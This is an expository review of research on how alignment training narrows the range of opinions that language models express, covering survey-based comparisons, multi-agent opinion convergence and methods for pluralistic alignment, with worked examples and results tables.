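Training on a single reference can make each model's answers uniform without making different models' answers alike. Suppose two developers in the imaginary country with the 60/30/10 split each train a model on compulsory voting. Assume that a model trained on only one reference repeats that reference's position every time. The table shows how often two answers would take the same position, averaged over the possible random choices.

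| References | Two answers from one model | One answer from each model |
|---|---|---|
| Many random citizens' answers for each model | 46% | 46% |
| One random citizen's answer for each model | 100% | 46% |
| The majority's answer for both | 100% | 100% |
| One random citizen's answer for the first model, whose output trains the second | 100% | 100% |

With independent random references, the two models agree 46% of the time whether each developer uses one reference or thousands. Agreement above that level requires something the developers have in common, such as the same rule for choosing references, the same pretraining text or the same reward model. One developer may also have trained on the other's output. Comparing different models can't show how many references each developer used or distinguish the majority rule in the third row from the copying in the fourth.

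Shared pretraining text probably explains some of the similarity, since Parikh's base models, which came from more than one developer, already favoured the common answers. Developers also train on other models' output, as with Olmo 3's fine-tuning data. DeepSeek trained the repetitive V3-0324 partly on output from its own reasoning model. But such training evidently does not always make answers conventional, since V3.2's training lineage also includes model-written reasoning, and it was the third least conventional of the 105 models.

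Models from the same developer resemble each other in their rarer answers. The census included 93 models that had at least one other model from the same developer, and for 56 of them the most similar model was from that developer. The models' general tendency to give common or rare answers would predict 43. Shared training data would produce this resemblance, but models from the same developer also share architecture and training methods.

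Variety within one model is more informative, because the first two rows of the table differ there. In Schaeffer and colleagues' tests, the average similarity was 0.805 within a model, and their figures imply about 0.65 between models, so each model had some tendencies of its own. But reward optimisation can also make a model give similar answers repeatedly. Jiang and colleagues leave the cause open, listing pretraining data, alignment, memorisation and contamination among the possibilities.

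An experiment could separate some of these causes. Parikh proposes training copies of an open base model with and without the model-written examples that contain the common word. Researchers could also test the effect of the number of references by training each copy on answers from different people, with one answer per prompt for some copies and many for others. If the copies trained on one answer per prompt each repeated themselves but gave different answers from one another, single references would be causing the uniformity within models but not the similarity between them.

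## Which opinions survive in aligned models

Karouzos and colleagues measured a 78% loss of diversity on contested prompts in Olmo 3 but could not tell whose views had disappeared. Opinion surveys can help because they record how many people gave each answer, and researchers can ask a model the same questions.

### Distance from a survey

Suppose a model gives position A on compulsory voting 99% of the time, and positions B and C 0.5% of the time each. Its *total variation distance* from the country's 60/30/10, the measure that Groot and colleagues used for next words, is

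½ × (|0.99 − 0.60| + |0.005 − 0.30| + |0.005 − 0.10|) = 0.39.

To match the country, 39% of the model's answers would have to change. This measure treats all changes alike, although C (compulsory only in national elections) lies between A (never compulsory) and B (always compulsory). *Wasserstein distance*, which Suh and colleagues used for survey answers, also counts how far each answer has to move. Here 9.5% of the answers must move one step, from A to C, and 29.5% must move two steps, from A to B:

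0.095 × 1 + 0.295 × 2 = 0.685.

The largest possible distance is two steps, so dividing the distance by two and subtracting the result from 1 gives a match of 0.66, where 1 is perfect. A model that picked positions at random would score 0.85. By these measures, a model that almost always gives the majority's view can represent a divided country less accurately than one that picks at random.

### Early comparisons

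In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) introduced the Wasserstein match and OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 questions from Pew polls with answers from 60 groups of Americans. They tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs by measuring the probability each model gave to each option's letter. The answers of each of the 60 groups were closer to those of the American public as a whole than any model's were.

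The table compares two OpenAI models, davinci (a base model) and text-davinci-003 (trained on human feedback).

| Match with the group's answers | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The tuned model, text-davinci-003, matched every group in the table less well. The match fell least for liberals and high earners, so they ended up better represented than conservatives and the poor. It fell for every group because the model typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option, which is far from the spread of answers in any divided group. That option tended to be the most common one among liberals and moderates. For example, more than 99% of the model's answers expressed approval of Joe Biden, although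 some liberals did not approve of him.

Tuning did not always have this effect, since AI21's tuned model stayed close to the base models. All nine models were also a poor match for people over 65, widowed people and frequent churchgoers. Almost none of OpenAI's annotators for InstructGPT were over 65, but that can't explain the poor match in base models, which had no annotators.

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) extended the comparison to other countries in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, using GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 questions from Pew's international polls and the World Values Survey. An Anthropic model trained with RLHF and Constitutional AI gave answers closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy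 matters more, the model had a 1.35% probability of choosing the economy, although 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose it.

Durmus and colleagues expected the amount of RLHF to affect whose opinions the model matched, but found no strong effect. The pretraining text, most of it in English, may have mattered more, but they left that question for later work.

### Where people agree and where they don't

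Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) brought together 20 datasets in *SimBench*, a much broader test. It includes both earlier question sets, along with moral dilemmas, risky choices and personality questionnaires, and its participants come from more than 130 countries. A model receives a description of a group and predicts how its members answered. The score is

S = 100 × (1 − distance from people to model / distance from people to an even split),

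using total variation distance. A perfect prediction scores 100, and giving every option the same share scores 0. An even split is 0.27 away from the imaginary country, so the model that answers A 99% of the time would score 100 × (1 − 0.39/0.27), or about −46. In practice, Hu and colleagues average the denominator over each dataset, because it would be zero for a population that was itself evenly split.

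The best of 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below 0. Larger models generally did better, but reasoning more before answering didn't meaningfully help. Models did best on standard opinion surveys and worst on questionnaires about conspiracy beliefs, manipulative personality traits and taste in jokes, where even the leading models often did worse than guessing an even split. Hu and colleagues suspect that alignment makes it harder for a model to imitate people whose views or character go against what developers want from it.

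They then compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions, sorting the questions by *normalised entropy*. This is entropy divided by its maximum, so 0 means everyone agrees and 1 means an even split. Where people mostly agreed, tuning raised the score by up to 40 points. The gain shrank almost linearly as disagreement grew, and disappeared at a normalised entropy of about 0.8. On the most divided questions, the tuned models scored worse than the base models.

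The imaginary country's normalised entropy is 0.90/ln 3, or 0.82, which is very close to the crossover at 0.8. A country split 90/8/2 would be at 0.34, where tuning helps. On a yes-or-no question, 0.8 means a split of about 76 to 24, so if this pattern holds, tuning should do harm mainly where the minority is larger than about a quarter.

Hu and colleagues also split the average effect of tuning into two parts. The fall in the entropy of the models' predictions lowered scores by 1.74 points, while the other effects of tuning, probably including a better understanding of the instructions, raised them by 6.46. Centaur, a Llama model tuned on human behaviour in psychology experiments, instead improved on its base model mainly by keeping the spread of answers on questions that divide people. Its score of 8.5 was only about half that of Llama's general-purpose tuned version.

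Hu and colleagues tested base and tuned models differently, which complicates these comparisons. They read the base models' predictions from the probabilities of the option letters, but asked the tuned models to write out percentages. Using the method that suits each kind of model is fair if the aim is to find the best simulator, but part of the measured gain could come from the format. The test may also understate how far a tuned model's everyday answers are from the public's, because somebody who asks a chatbot for its view on compulsory voting gets one answer, not a table of percentages.

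### Who loses

Scores fell when models had to predict a particular group's answers instead of a whole population's. For five leading models, the average drop was 9.9 points for groups defined by how religious they are and 5.0 for political groups, compared with 1.5 for age groups and 1.2 for men and women. Hu and colleagues chose questions on which groups differ most, so these drops are probably near the upper limit.

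*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) examines disagreement within countries. Models received short descriptions of real World Values Survey participants from twelve countries and predicted each person's answers to six questions. Ziaei then divided the standard deviation of the predictions by that of the real answers. On this measure, the model that answers A 99% of the time would keep about 17% of the imaginary country's spread.

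| Version (70 billion parameters) | Spread compared with people | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, base | 122% | 50.3% |
| Tülu 3, after fine-tuning | 59% | 51.2% |
| Tülu 3, after DPO | 64% | 49.7% |
| Tülu 3, after reinforcement learning | 60% | 50.6% |

Fine-tuning removed half the spread in the model's answers and hardly improved its predictions. Some of the lost spread may have been random error, since the base model's answers varied more than people's. Always giving each question's most common answer would have been right 52.6% of the time.

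During these stages, the loss also became unequal between Western, rich and democratic countries and the rest. Further fine-tuning on survey answers widened the gap, leaving 70–87% of the human spread in the Western group but only 11% in Nigeria. A smaller Qwen model showed little difference between the two groups, so the gap is not a general rule. Six questions are also a narrow basis for judging any country.

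A similar loss occurs when models write freely as members of a group. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) compared four models from 2023 with 3,200 people in the United States, covering 16 identities defined by race, gender, age or disability. For each identity, they collected 100 answers per question from people and 100 from each model. The models' answers were less varied on nearly every measure. When the researchers sorted the answers into five categories, those from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to fall into only three. When asked about life as a non-binary person, models often wrote about other people ignoring their pronouns, while some people explained that they use more than one set of pronouns.

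Wang and colleagues attribute the loss of differences within groups to loss functions such as cross-entropy, which they say reward the likeliest text. But the mathematics of fine-tuning shows that cross-entropy by itself doesn't favour common answers. Reward training can't be the only cause either, because one of the four models was trained on data with moralising answers removed, and its answers also varied little. Raising the temperature did not solve the problem. At 1.4, GPT-4 produced nonsense, and its answers still varied less in meaning than people's did.

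### Rare views and misdescribed views

If only one in 200 of a model's answers supports position C, most users will never see that position, but a user who asks for the case for C may still get a good one. Another model might mention C often but describe its supporters as indecisive. Presenting C more often would help its supporters with the first model and harm them with the second.

A model can misdescribe a country's opinions when asked for them. Using GlobalOpinionQA, Durmus and colleagues asked a model how someone from Russia would judge sex between unmarried adults. The model gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 74% and "morally acceptable" 0.5%, while the real shares among Russians were about 31% and 42%. Its written explanation cited traditional family values and Orthodox Christianity. On average, naming a country moved the model's answers closer to that country's, but asking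 the questions in Russian did not make its answers most similar to those of Russians.

Santurkar and colleagues found that OpenAI's and AI21's models represented a group's opinions better when asked to answer as a member of that group. They tried three ways of describing each of 22 groups and kept the best result for each question. Most groups gained by a similar amount, so the groups a model had represented worst remained the worst represented.

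Wang and colleagues found that models sometimes describe a group as outsiders do. They compared the models' answers with those of group members and of people asked to answer on behalf of a group they don't belong to. When the models were asked what life is like for a White person, a non-binary person or a person with impaired vision, their answers were closer to the outsiders' on most measures. GPT-4, writing about immigration as a person with impaired vision, mentioned not being able to see "the images of crowds at the border". Text on the internet rarely states its author's identity, so a phrase such as "a blind person" often comes from somebody writing about blind people. Using a typical name, such as Darnell Pierre, instead of the label "Black man" usually brought the answers closer to those of Black participants.

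Dierking and colleagues found that one-sided fine-tuning made models worse at taking the opposing side on request. They also tested whether the models still understood that side. They described a value, such as putting the group before the individual, and asked the model either to choose the action that fits it or only to say which action fits. This distinguishes a model that refuses to follow the instruction from one that has lost the more basic ability to identify the right action. As training continued, models could no longer identify the right action on most of the questions where they failed to follow the instruction.

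Further fine-tuning only on identifying the right action restored much of the models' lost ability to take the opposing side and mostly left their default answers unchanged. A developer could therefore train a model to keep a single default position and still represent the others accurately. Because the training data was so one-sided, the experiment does not show how often commercial models lose this ability.

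### Problems with surveying a model

A model may choose an answer because of its position in the list. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) gave 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey. Every model had a substantial bias towards or against the option labelled "A", whatever its content. When the researchers averaged over different orders of the options, the base models' answers were spread almost evenly across the options.

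Random guessing can explain some apparent political leanings. A model that guesses at random among three answers is 0.27 away from a group split 60/30/10 and 0.57 away from a group split 90/8/2, so it seems to represent the more divided group better. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that this pattern explained which groups models appeared to match, both in their own survey and in opinion surveys.

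The objection is strongest for base models, and it casts doubt on the claim that they share the opinions of people with low incomes. Santurkar and colleagues repeated their analysis with the options in other orders and report that their results held. But certainty under one order doesn't rule out position bias, because a model that always picks the first option looks completely certain in any single order, even though its answers are spread evenly across the options when averaged over all orders.

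Choosing from a list is also an unusual way to express an opinion. Text-davinci-003 and similar models refused only 1–2% of the multiple-choice questions, though their developers had encouraged them to avoid taking sides. When asked the question about unmarried adults in free text, Anthropic's model replied that it had no personal beliefs and that the answer depends on the situation. A multiple-choice test can't show whether a chatbot would present the different options fairly in a paragraph. In the experiments by Dierking and colleagues, some models that no longer picked the opposing side's option could still argue for that side in their own words, but they lost this ability too with more training.

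The way researchers ask for a distribution matters even more. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) told models how often a biased coin lands on heads and asked them to simulate a flip. The probabilities the models gave to "heads" were far from the stated rate. The researchers then tried three ways of asking for a distribution on questions about politics, values and books. The table shows the total variation distance between the models' answers and the real answers of the groups they were asked to imitate.

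| Method | GPT-4 | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Writing out percentages | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Writing 30 sample answers in a row | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Probabilities of the option letters | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| An even split, for comparison | 0.36 | 0.36 |

Both models described the distribution more accurately than they sampled from it. Their letter probabilities, which the early studies relied on, were less accurate than an even split. Sampling noise explains some of the difference between the first two rows, because even 30 perfect draws would miss the true shares by about 0.12, but it can't explain the third row.

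A model may contain information about minority opinion that its ordinary answers don't reflect. Asking "What share of people support compulsory voting?" could reveal much more of it than asking "Should voting be compulsory?" a thousand times. But this information is not very accurate. On the American questions, GPT-4's percentages were only slightly better than those of people guessing what other groups think, scoring 0.20 against 0.25 (lower is better). Models also gave stereotyped estimates, such as overestimating how keen Democrats were to read the books on a list. Adding a group's real answers to five similar questions greatly reduced that error.

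### When copies of a model discuss a question

Developers increasingly have several copies of a model discuss a problem, and social scientists use such groups to simulate public debate. If the copies start with different opinions, the discussion could preserve or remove those differences.

Debate between agents mostly removes their disagreements on questions with right answers. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) reports that 94–99% of initially divided groups were unanimous after twelve rounds of debate, compared with about 36% when the agents reconsidered alone. In shorter debates that turned a two-to-one split into unanimity, the initial majority's answer won 73–83% of the time. This agreement may be superficial. *Silent Dissent* (Ni, 2026) examined agents that gave in to a unanimous majority on factual questions and found traces of the fact behind their original answer in the models' internal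 layers.

Groups of model copies lose much of their disagreement even on contested questions, where there is no right answer to converge on. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026) gave 25 copies of a small model different occupations and opinions, with twelve on each side and one neutral. The copies discussed abortion, climate policy, immigration or the direction of a country's politics for ten rounds. As a control, the same copies reread and rewrote their own statements without seeing anyone else's.

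The variance of opinion fell by 44% on average in the control runs. Nearly all of this drop came between the first and second rounds, when the prompts stopped telling agents how strongly to word their views, so the prompt change may explain part of it. When agents discussed their views, variance fell by 70–86%, depending on who could read whom. Discussion groups ended with less variance than their controls in 98 of 108 runs.

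The agents' opinions became more extreme on average, whereas the groups would have become neutral if each agent had moved towards the average opinion. In 53 runs, every agent with an opinion ended on the same side. Three sets of prompts designed to protect disagreement kept more of it, but mostly delayed the loss by about one round.

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) offer a mathematical account of how one side wins in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*. They told agents only how many others supported each of two opinions. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, the probability of choosing the first opinion closely followed

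P(m) = ½ × (1 + tanh(β(m + h))),

where m is the first opinion's share of the group minus the second's, β is the strength of conformity (not the KL penalty here) and h is the model's own bias. Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.1, a slight bias towards A over B. In an evenly divided group, an agent chooses A 60% of the time. As others do the same, the majority grows, and the formula predicts that a large group will settle at about 99% for A. If 90% of the group supports B at the start, an agent chooses A only 6% of the time, and the group settles at about 96% for B. The model's bias therefore decides the outcome only when the starting majority is not too large, and the losing opinion nearly disappears either way.

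With a stronger bias, the starting majority no longer affects the outcome. Copies of Gemma 3 always ended up supporting renewable energy over fossil fuels, even when nearly all of them started out favoring fossil fuels. On whether to classify people by self-identified gender or biological sex, they chose self-identification when they started evenly split, but usually stayed with biological sex when about 90% started with that view.

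Newer models differ widely in how much disagreement they keep. In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026) had ten copies of a model discuss subsidies for electric cars for 20 rounds. Some groups had mixed opinions, and others had two committed camps. The table gives the standard deviation of the final opinions, which were measured on a scale from −1 to 1. The mixed groups started with a standard deviation of 0.47.

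| Model | Mixed group | Two committed camps |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.08 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.12 | 0.39 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.21 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.34 | 0.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.36 | 0.50 |

The two camps stayed apart in GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, and GPT-4.1's supporters of subsidies became more extreme. Every committed agent in all five models stayed on its side without discussion, but only 60% of Claude Opus 5's did with discussion. In the mixed groups, however, Claude Opus 5's opinions converged just as much when the agents only answered the survey repeatedly and never read one another's statements, so discussion was not always the cause. The models ranked similarly on a second topic, the four-day working week, but both topics are economic and each group contained copies of a single model.

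Opposed positions can also persist if agents mostly hear from those who agree with them. When GPT-4.1's agents could choose whom to listen to, they picked others with similar opinions, and their mixed groups stayed more divided (0.44 instead of 0.34). *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (Cau, Failla and Rossetti, 2026) similarly reports that links between like-minded agents can preserve distinct opinions, though the effect depends on the model.

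*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) reaches a different conclusion. In its simulations with up to 10,000 agents, the network's connectivity did not explain the outcome. These findings may be compatible, because a network can have many links or few without separating the two sides. The networks that Fadel and colleagues used were not based on opinion either, and only two of their 108 discussions ended with at least seven firm supporters on each side.

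## Training models to represent several views

A developer who wants positions B and C on compulsory voting to survive training still has to decide what counts as a good answer. The model could describe all three positions, argue for whichever one the user asks for, or choose one at random in proportion to the country's 60/30/10 split. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, named these targets *Overton pluralism*, *steerable pluralism* and *distributional pluralism*, respectively, and most later research uses their terms.

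### Three targets for one question

| Target | Response to "Should voting be compulsory?" |
|---|---|
| Overton | "Some people want to keep the freedom to stay at home. Others want everyone to vote so that rich and poor have equal influence. A smaller group would require it only in national elections." |
| Steerable | To a user who asks for an answer that puts equal influence first: "Yes. When voting is optional, the poor vote less and politicians ignore them." |
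| Distributional | Over 1,000 samples, about 600 answers argue for A, 300 for B and 100 for C. |

In political science, the *Overton window* is the range of views that the public considers acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths" of the population agree with it. Developers may add restrictions, for example on safety. An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers and no others. To find them, Sorensen and colleagues suggest surveying people, grouping their answers, and setting a minimum level of support. C would be included with a minimum of 5% but not with a minimum of 15%, so a developer who stops training on the majority's answer alone can still exclude C by setting the minimum too high.

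For steerable pluralism, the developer chooses a set of attributes, such as values, schools of thought or cultures, and the model's answer must follow from whichever one the user specifies. Distributional pluralism has a simple formula, which Wu and Bodhwani write as

P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g).

P_M is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, and P_H is the share of people in population g who give that answer.

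Each target needs its own kind of evidence. For Overton pluralism, researchers must show that real people hold the views in the answer and that no important view is missing. For steerable pluralism, they must show more than that the answer changes with the request, since a model could switch to a stereotype. Distributional pluralism requires the model's answers to match the population's shares, and Wu and Bodhwani add that rare answers must remain possible. A model that answers 65/35/0 has a total variation distance of only 0.10 from the country, but it never answers C.

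A model that meets one target may fail another. The distributional model in the table never mentions more than one position at a time, and the Overton model never takes a position. Researchers have also studied some targets more than others. Wu and Bodhwani sorted 29 papers by target and by the population they used, counting a paper more than once if it tested several combinations. Of the 38 entries, 18 concerned distributional pluralism, 16 steerable and only four Overton.

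### One long answer in place of several short ones

Diversity scores fall even when training only replaces answers that give differing opinions with answers that each summarize every side. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) argue in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* that this is largely what happens. They compared the base and chat versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, drawing five answers to each of 434 short questions about controversial topics and 50 open-ended questions, many of them from online forums. On the controversial questions, the chat model's answers were twice as similar in wording as the base model's (0.36 against 0.17), but also eleven times as long.

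The researchers then looked for useful content that the chat model had dropped. GPT-4 rated, from 1 to 5, how fully a chat answer covered a base answer's content, and also rated how helpful the base answer was. On the open-ended questions, base answers with a lot of content missing from the chat answers tended to be unhelpful; one was a block of machine-readable data. For the controversial questions, GPT-4 also sorted the answers into "yes", "no", "both" and "other". The base model mostly answered yes or no, while the chat model presented both sides far more often and more consistently across samples.

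A fall in diversity scores does not prove that views have vanished. Ziems and colleagues note a suggestion that ordinary chatbot training is compatible with Overton pluralism, because long answers usually include a few perspectives. The ability to give such answers also seems to come from pretraining, since Lake and colleagues got very similar answers from base models by putting suitable examples and hints in the prompt.

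But the test could easily miss the loss of a minority view. A position that appears in 10% of a base model's answers is absent from 59% of batches of five. GPT-4 is also a tuned model, so it might rate an unusual position as unhelpful for the same reasons the chat model left it out. The question set also includes one about whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's ark, where presenting both sides is false balance.

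An answer can also get the label "both" even if it treats one side poorly. For example, a paragraph might argue for voluntary voting in nine sentences and end, "However, some people support compulsory voting." It mentions compulsory voting but doesn't explain why anyone supports it, or whether those people are 3% or 30% of the country. It also lacks the earnest defence that Mill wanted opposing views to get.

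Lake and colleagues' questions were also obviously controversial. Everyday requests often involve values without looking controversial, and a model may take a side in its answer without saying so. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. The researchers asked 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose between replies to such prompts. The replies differed on two dimensions from the World Values Survey: traditional versus secular values, and economic and physical security versus self-expression.

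People in every country varied widely on both dimensions. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, their average positions were almost all secular and self-expressive, and their range covered only 41% of people's preferences. Some models shifted towards tradition and security in Hindi. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 did not reliably broaden the range of values in the answers. Lake and colleagues' defence doesn't apply to an ordinary reply to a grieving user, because such a reply doesn't list alternatives.

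### Combining models of different communities

*Modular Pluralism* (2024) describes how to pursue all three targets without retraining the main model. The researchers fine-tuned six copies of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on news and social media from the left, centre and right. Each of these community models comments on a given question, and the main model uses the comments in one of three ways.

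- For an Overton answer, it summarises all of them.
- For a steerable answer, it picks the comment that best reflects the requested attribute and bases its answer on that.
- For a distributional answer, it reads one comment at a time and gives a probability for each option. A program then averages these probabilities, weighting each community by its share of the population.

Suppose a developer had one community model each for supporters of A, B and C. Given each one's comments in turn, the main model might produce splits of 90/5/5, 10/80/10 and 10/20/70. Weighting these by 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 gives an average of 58/29/13, close to the country's 60/30/10 split.

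In the experiments, Overton answers covered 68.5% more of the relevant values on average. Simply telling a model to reflect diverse perspectives worked less reliably and often produced a rigid "on one hand, on the other" template. The gains in steering were smaller. ChatGPT, asked to answer American survey questions as a member of a given group, chose the group's most common answer 53.1% of the time alone and 56.4% with the community models.

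On moral dilemmas, ordinary tuned models were nearly certain even when the case was ambiguous, while base models were unsure even when it was clear. Adding the community models made the tuned models less certain and the base models more certain. The overall distance from the target was 16.1% lower than with the best alternative, but the change in certainty suggests that tuned models lost some justified confidence about the clear cases.

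A developer can add a community later by training one small model, which takes much less compute than retraining a large one. However, Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, objects that the method assumes each community model represents its population well, which is hard to test. Left, centre and right are also poor substitutes for A, B and C if every party contains supporters of all three.

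### Rewarding an answer for the views it covers

In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) train a single model to give Overton answers without being asked. They start from 218,000 social situations with relevant perspectives, remove duplicates, and make sure each situation has at least five distinct perspectives. They then train an embedding model to recognise when two sentences express the same perspective.

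The language model first learns, by fine-tuning, to write a list of perspectives followed by a readable summary. Reinforcement learning then scores its lists. A matching procedure pairs each perspective on the list with at most one reference perspective, and each reference with at most one item on the list, so three versions of A can't earn credit for three views. Leaving aside the steps in which the scores rise, the reward is

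R = 1.5 × coverage + 0.3 × uniqueness + format.

Coverage is the fraction of reference perspectives that the list matches, uniqueness is the fraction of the list that isn't repetition, and correct formatting adds at most 0.2. If the references are A, B and C, a list with A, B and a paraphrase of A scores two thirds on both coverage and uniqueness, which gives 1.2 before formatting. A list with A, B and C scores 1.8 before formatting. Puri and colleagues' reward for sets of answers works similarly, but it requires a program that can check each answer.

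The table compares the resulting model with others on Fu and colleagues' own test and on OP-Bench, an outside test of social and political questions. The first column is the average probability that an answer expresses the reference perspectives, as estimated by another model.

| Model | Own test (%) | OP-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, asked for several views | 27.3 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3-8B, after the training, not asked | 47.2 | 0.428 |
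| Modular Pluralism | 39.2 | 0.389 |
| GPT-5.4, asked for several views | 39.2 | 0.441 |

The method clearly works on a small model. But its lead over GPT-5.4 disappears on the outside test, so part of that lead probably comes from learning what Fu and colleagues' references look like.

Without the uniqueness reward, answers kept getting longer during training, because a longer list has more chances of a match. But giving uniqueness as much weight as coverage lowered a smaller Qwen model's score on situations with five perspectives from 54.6 to 43.7.

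A language model wrote the references and people only reviewed them, although Fu and colleagues call them human perspectives. They acknowledge that the collection may favour the values of majority groups. If the language model left out position C, an answer earns no reward for mentioning it, and training could remove C from answers that used to include it. Coverage also doesn't measure how readers respond. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) points out that adding one group's perspective can make another group approve of the answer less, and that longer answers are harder to read.

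### Training on whole distributions

In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) base a training method on the fact that cross-entropy training on randomly drawn answers pushes a model toward the population's actual distribution of answers. They collected more than 90 tasks with no single right answer, such as predicting a person's survey responses, writing poems in a given form or drawing numbers from a distribution.

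Each training example contains a task description followed by many answers from the same source, in random order. The model is trained to predict only the answers, in a single pass through the data. It has only the description to predict the first answer from, so it does best by spreading its probability over every answer that fits. For later answers, it can also use the earlier ones. If a citizen has already given four conservative responses, the model should predict a fifth. The same training therefore works toward both the distributional target and, through the earlier answers, the steerable one.

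The researchers applied the method to three base models and tested them on datasets left out of training. The table gives the results for GlobalOpinionQA, the international survey questions, as Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is 0 when they match.

| Model | Base | Developer's finished version | Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters | 0.094 | 0.270 | 0.077 |
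| Qwen3, 14 billion | 0.088 | 0.274 | 0.090 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.108 | 0.163 | 0.091 |

Across seven datasets and three models, Spectrum Tuning did better than the base model in 10 of 21 comparisons, equally well in 10 and worse in one. The finished versions of the models were further from the target than the base models in all but one comparison. Spectrum Tuning is a large improvement on the finished versions but a modest one on the base models, though the tuned models put over 90% of their probability on valid answers, compared with only about half for the base models.

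Spectrum Tuning made predictions about individuals only slightly more accurate, but it made the model's confidence in them much more realistic. Given some of a person's answers to the World Values Survey, Gemma's finished version predicted the rest correctly 40.4% of the time and the Spectrum version 42.6%. The finished version's stated probabilities were off by about 22 percentage points on average, and the Spectrum version's by less than one. The Spectrum version's probabilities are therefore a better guide to when a model should ask about a user's values instead of guessing.

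These models are not good chatbots. They do about as well as base models on general tests, but worse than the finished versions, and they often ignore instructions such as "in five words". Sorensen, Newman and colleagues suggest that giving the single best reply and matching a distribution may conflict so much that developers will need a separate model for each.

Jo tested a more direct approach on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, fine-tuning it on the percentages of Americans who chose each option in OpinionQA. The average Wasserstein distance was 0.22 for the original model over the whole dataset and 0.13 for the trained model on questions it had not seen. Raising the original model's temperature, without training, lowered the distance to 0.17. More than half of the improvement may therefore have come from making the model less certain, which requires no knowledge of who believes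 what. Suh and colleagues' larger experiment on Pew questions is better evidence that such training teaches real opinions, because it had separate targets for different groups.

The training damaged other abilities. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Jo's model scored lower on almost all of the 15 topics shown, and its choices became less certain. Jo suspects that learning to spread probability over the letters A, B, C and D on opinion questions made the model worse at questions with one correct letter. In support of this, training the same model to match people's answers on the quiz show *Family Feud*, which uses words instead of letters, raised its general-knowledge scores. But that version cut off about a third of its stories and wrote jokes without punchlines.

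After the OpinionQA training, Jo asked the model for free-text views on subjects including the death penalty and universal healthcare, and saw no discernible change from the original model. A model can therefore learn to match a survey on multiple-choice questions without noticeably changing its free-text answers, which may matter more to chatbot users.

### Preference data with real alternatives

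Preference optimisation can't teach a model to favour a view that never appears among the answers people compare. If four candidate replies to a grieving user are all secular, a religious annotator can only choose the least bad reply. Zhang and colleagues found that this is the usual situation. When they sampled four answers from one model, the set included a traditional answer 15% of the time on average, and one that emphasised security 30% of the time.

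To remedy this, they ask the model for all four answers at once, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." They call this *negatively correlated sampling*, because each answer in the set makes another of the same kind less likely. The averages rose to 60% and 53%, although neither tradition nor security appears in the instruction.

To test whether this helps training, Zhang and colleagues paired the PRISM prompts with different sets of candidate answers. GPT-4o chose the candidate that best fitted a given value, and the researchers trained Llama models on those choices. With ordinary candidates, the fine-tuned models fitted that value better than the original model about half the time, as chance would predict. With the varied candidates, they did so about 70–90% of the time. Varied answers from one model also worked much better than ordinary answers from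 21 models. GPT-4o both made the choices and judged the results, which may have inflated the win rates, but it did so for every set of candidates.

The researchers used the method to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and 44% include the annotator's explanation of their choice. At least ten people compared answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so a developer can see how opinions differ on those prompts.

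A developer could still lose all this variety by fitting one reward model to the pooled comparisons, because that model would again rank answers by their Borda count. Zhang and colleagues also trained for only one value at a time. Their results show that a model can learn traditional values from suitable data, but not that one model can learn to serve both religious and secular users.

### Random, stereotyped and tailored answers

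Even a perfect distributional model would be an odd choice for giving advice, since chance would decide which position a user hears. A user who asked twice would get two different positions 54% of the time. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues recommend distributional matching for simulating populations and trying out surveys, but say its randomness is unwelcome where a model's behaviour needs tight control, as in customer service. A model that matches a population also repeats its harmful views at the rate people hold them, unless the developer filters them out.

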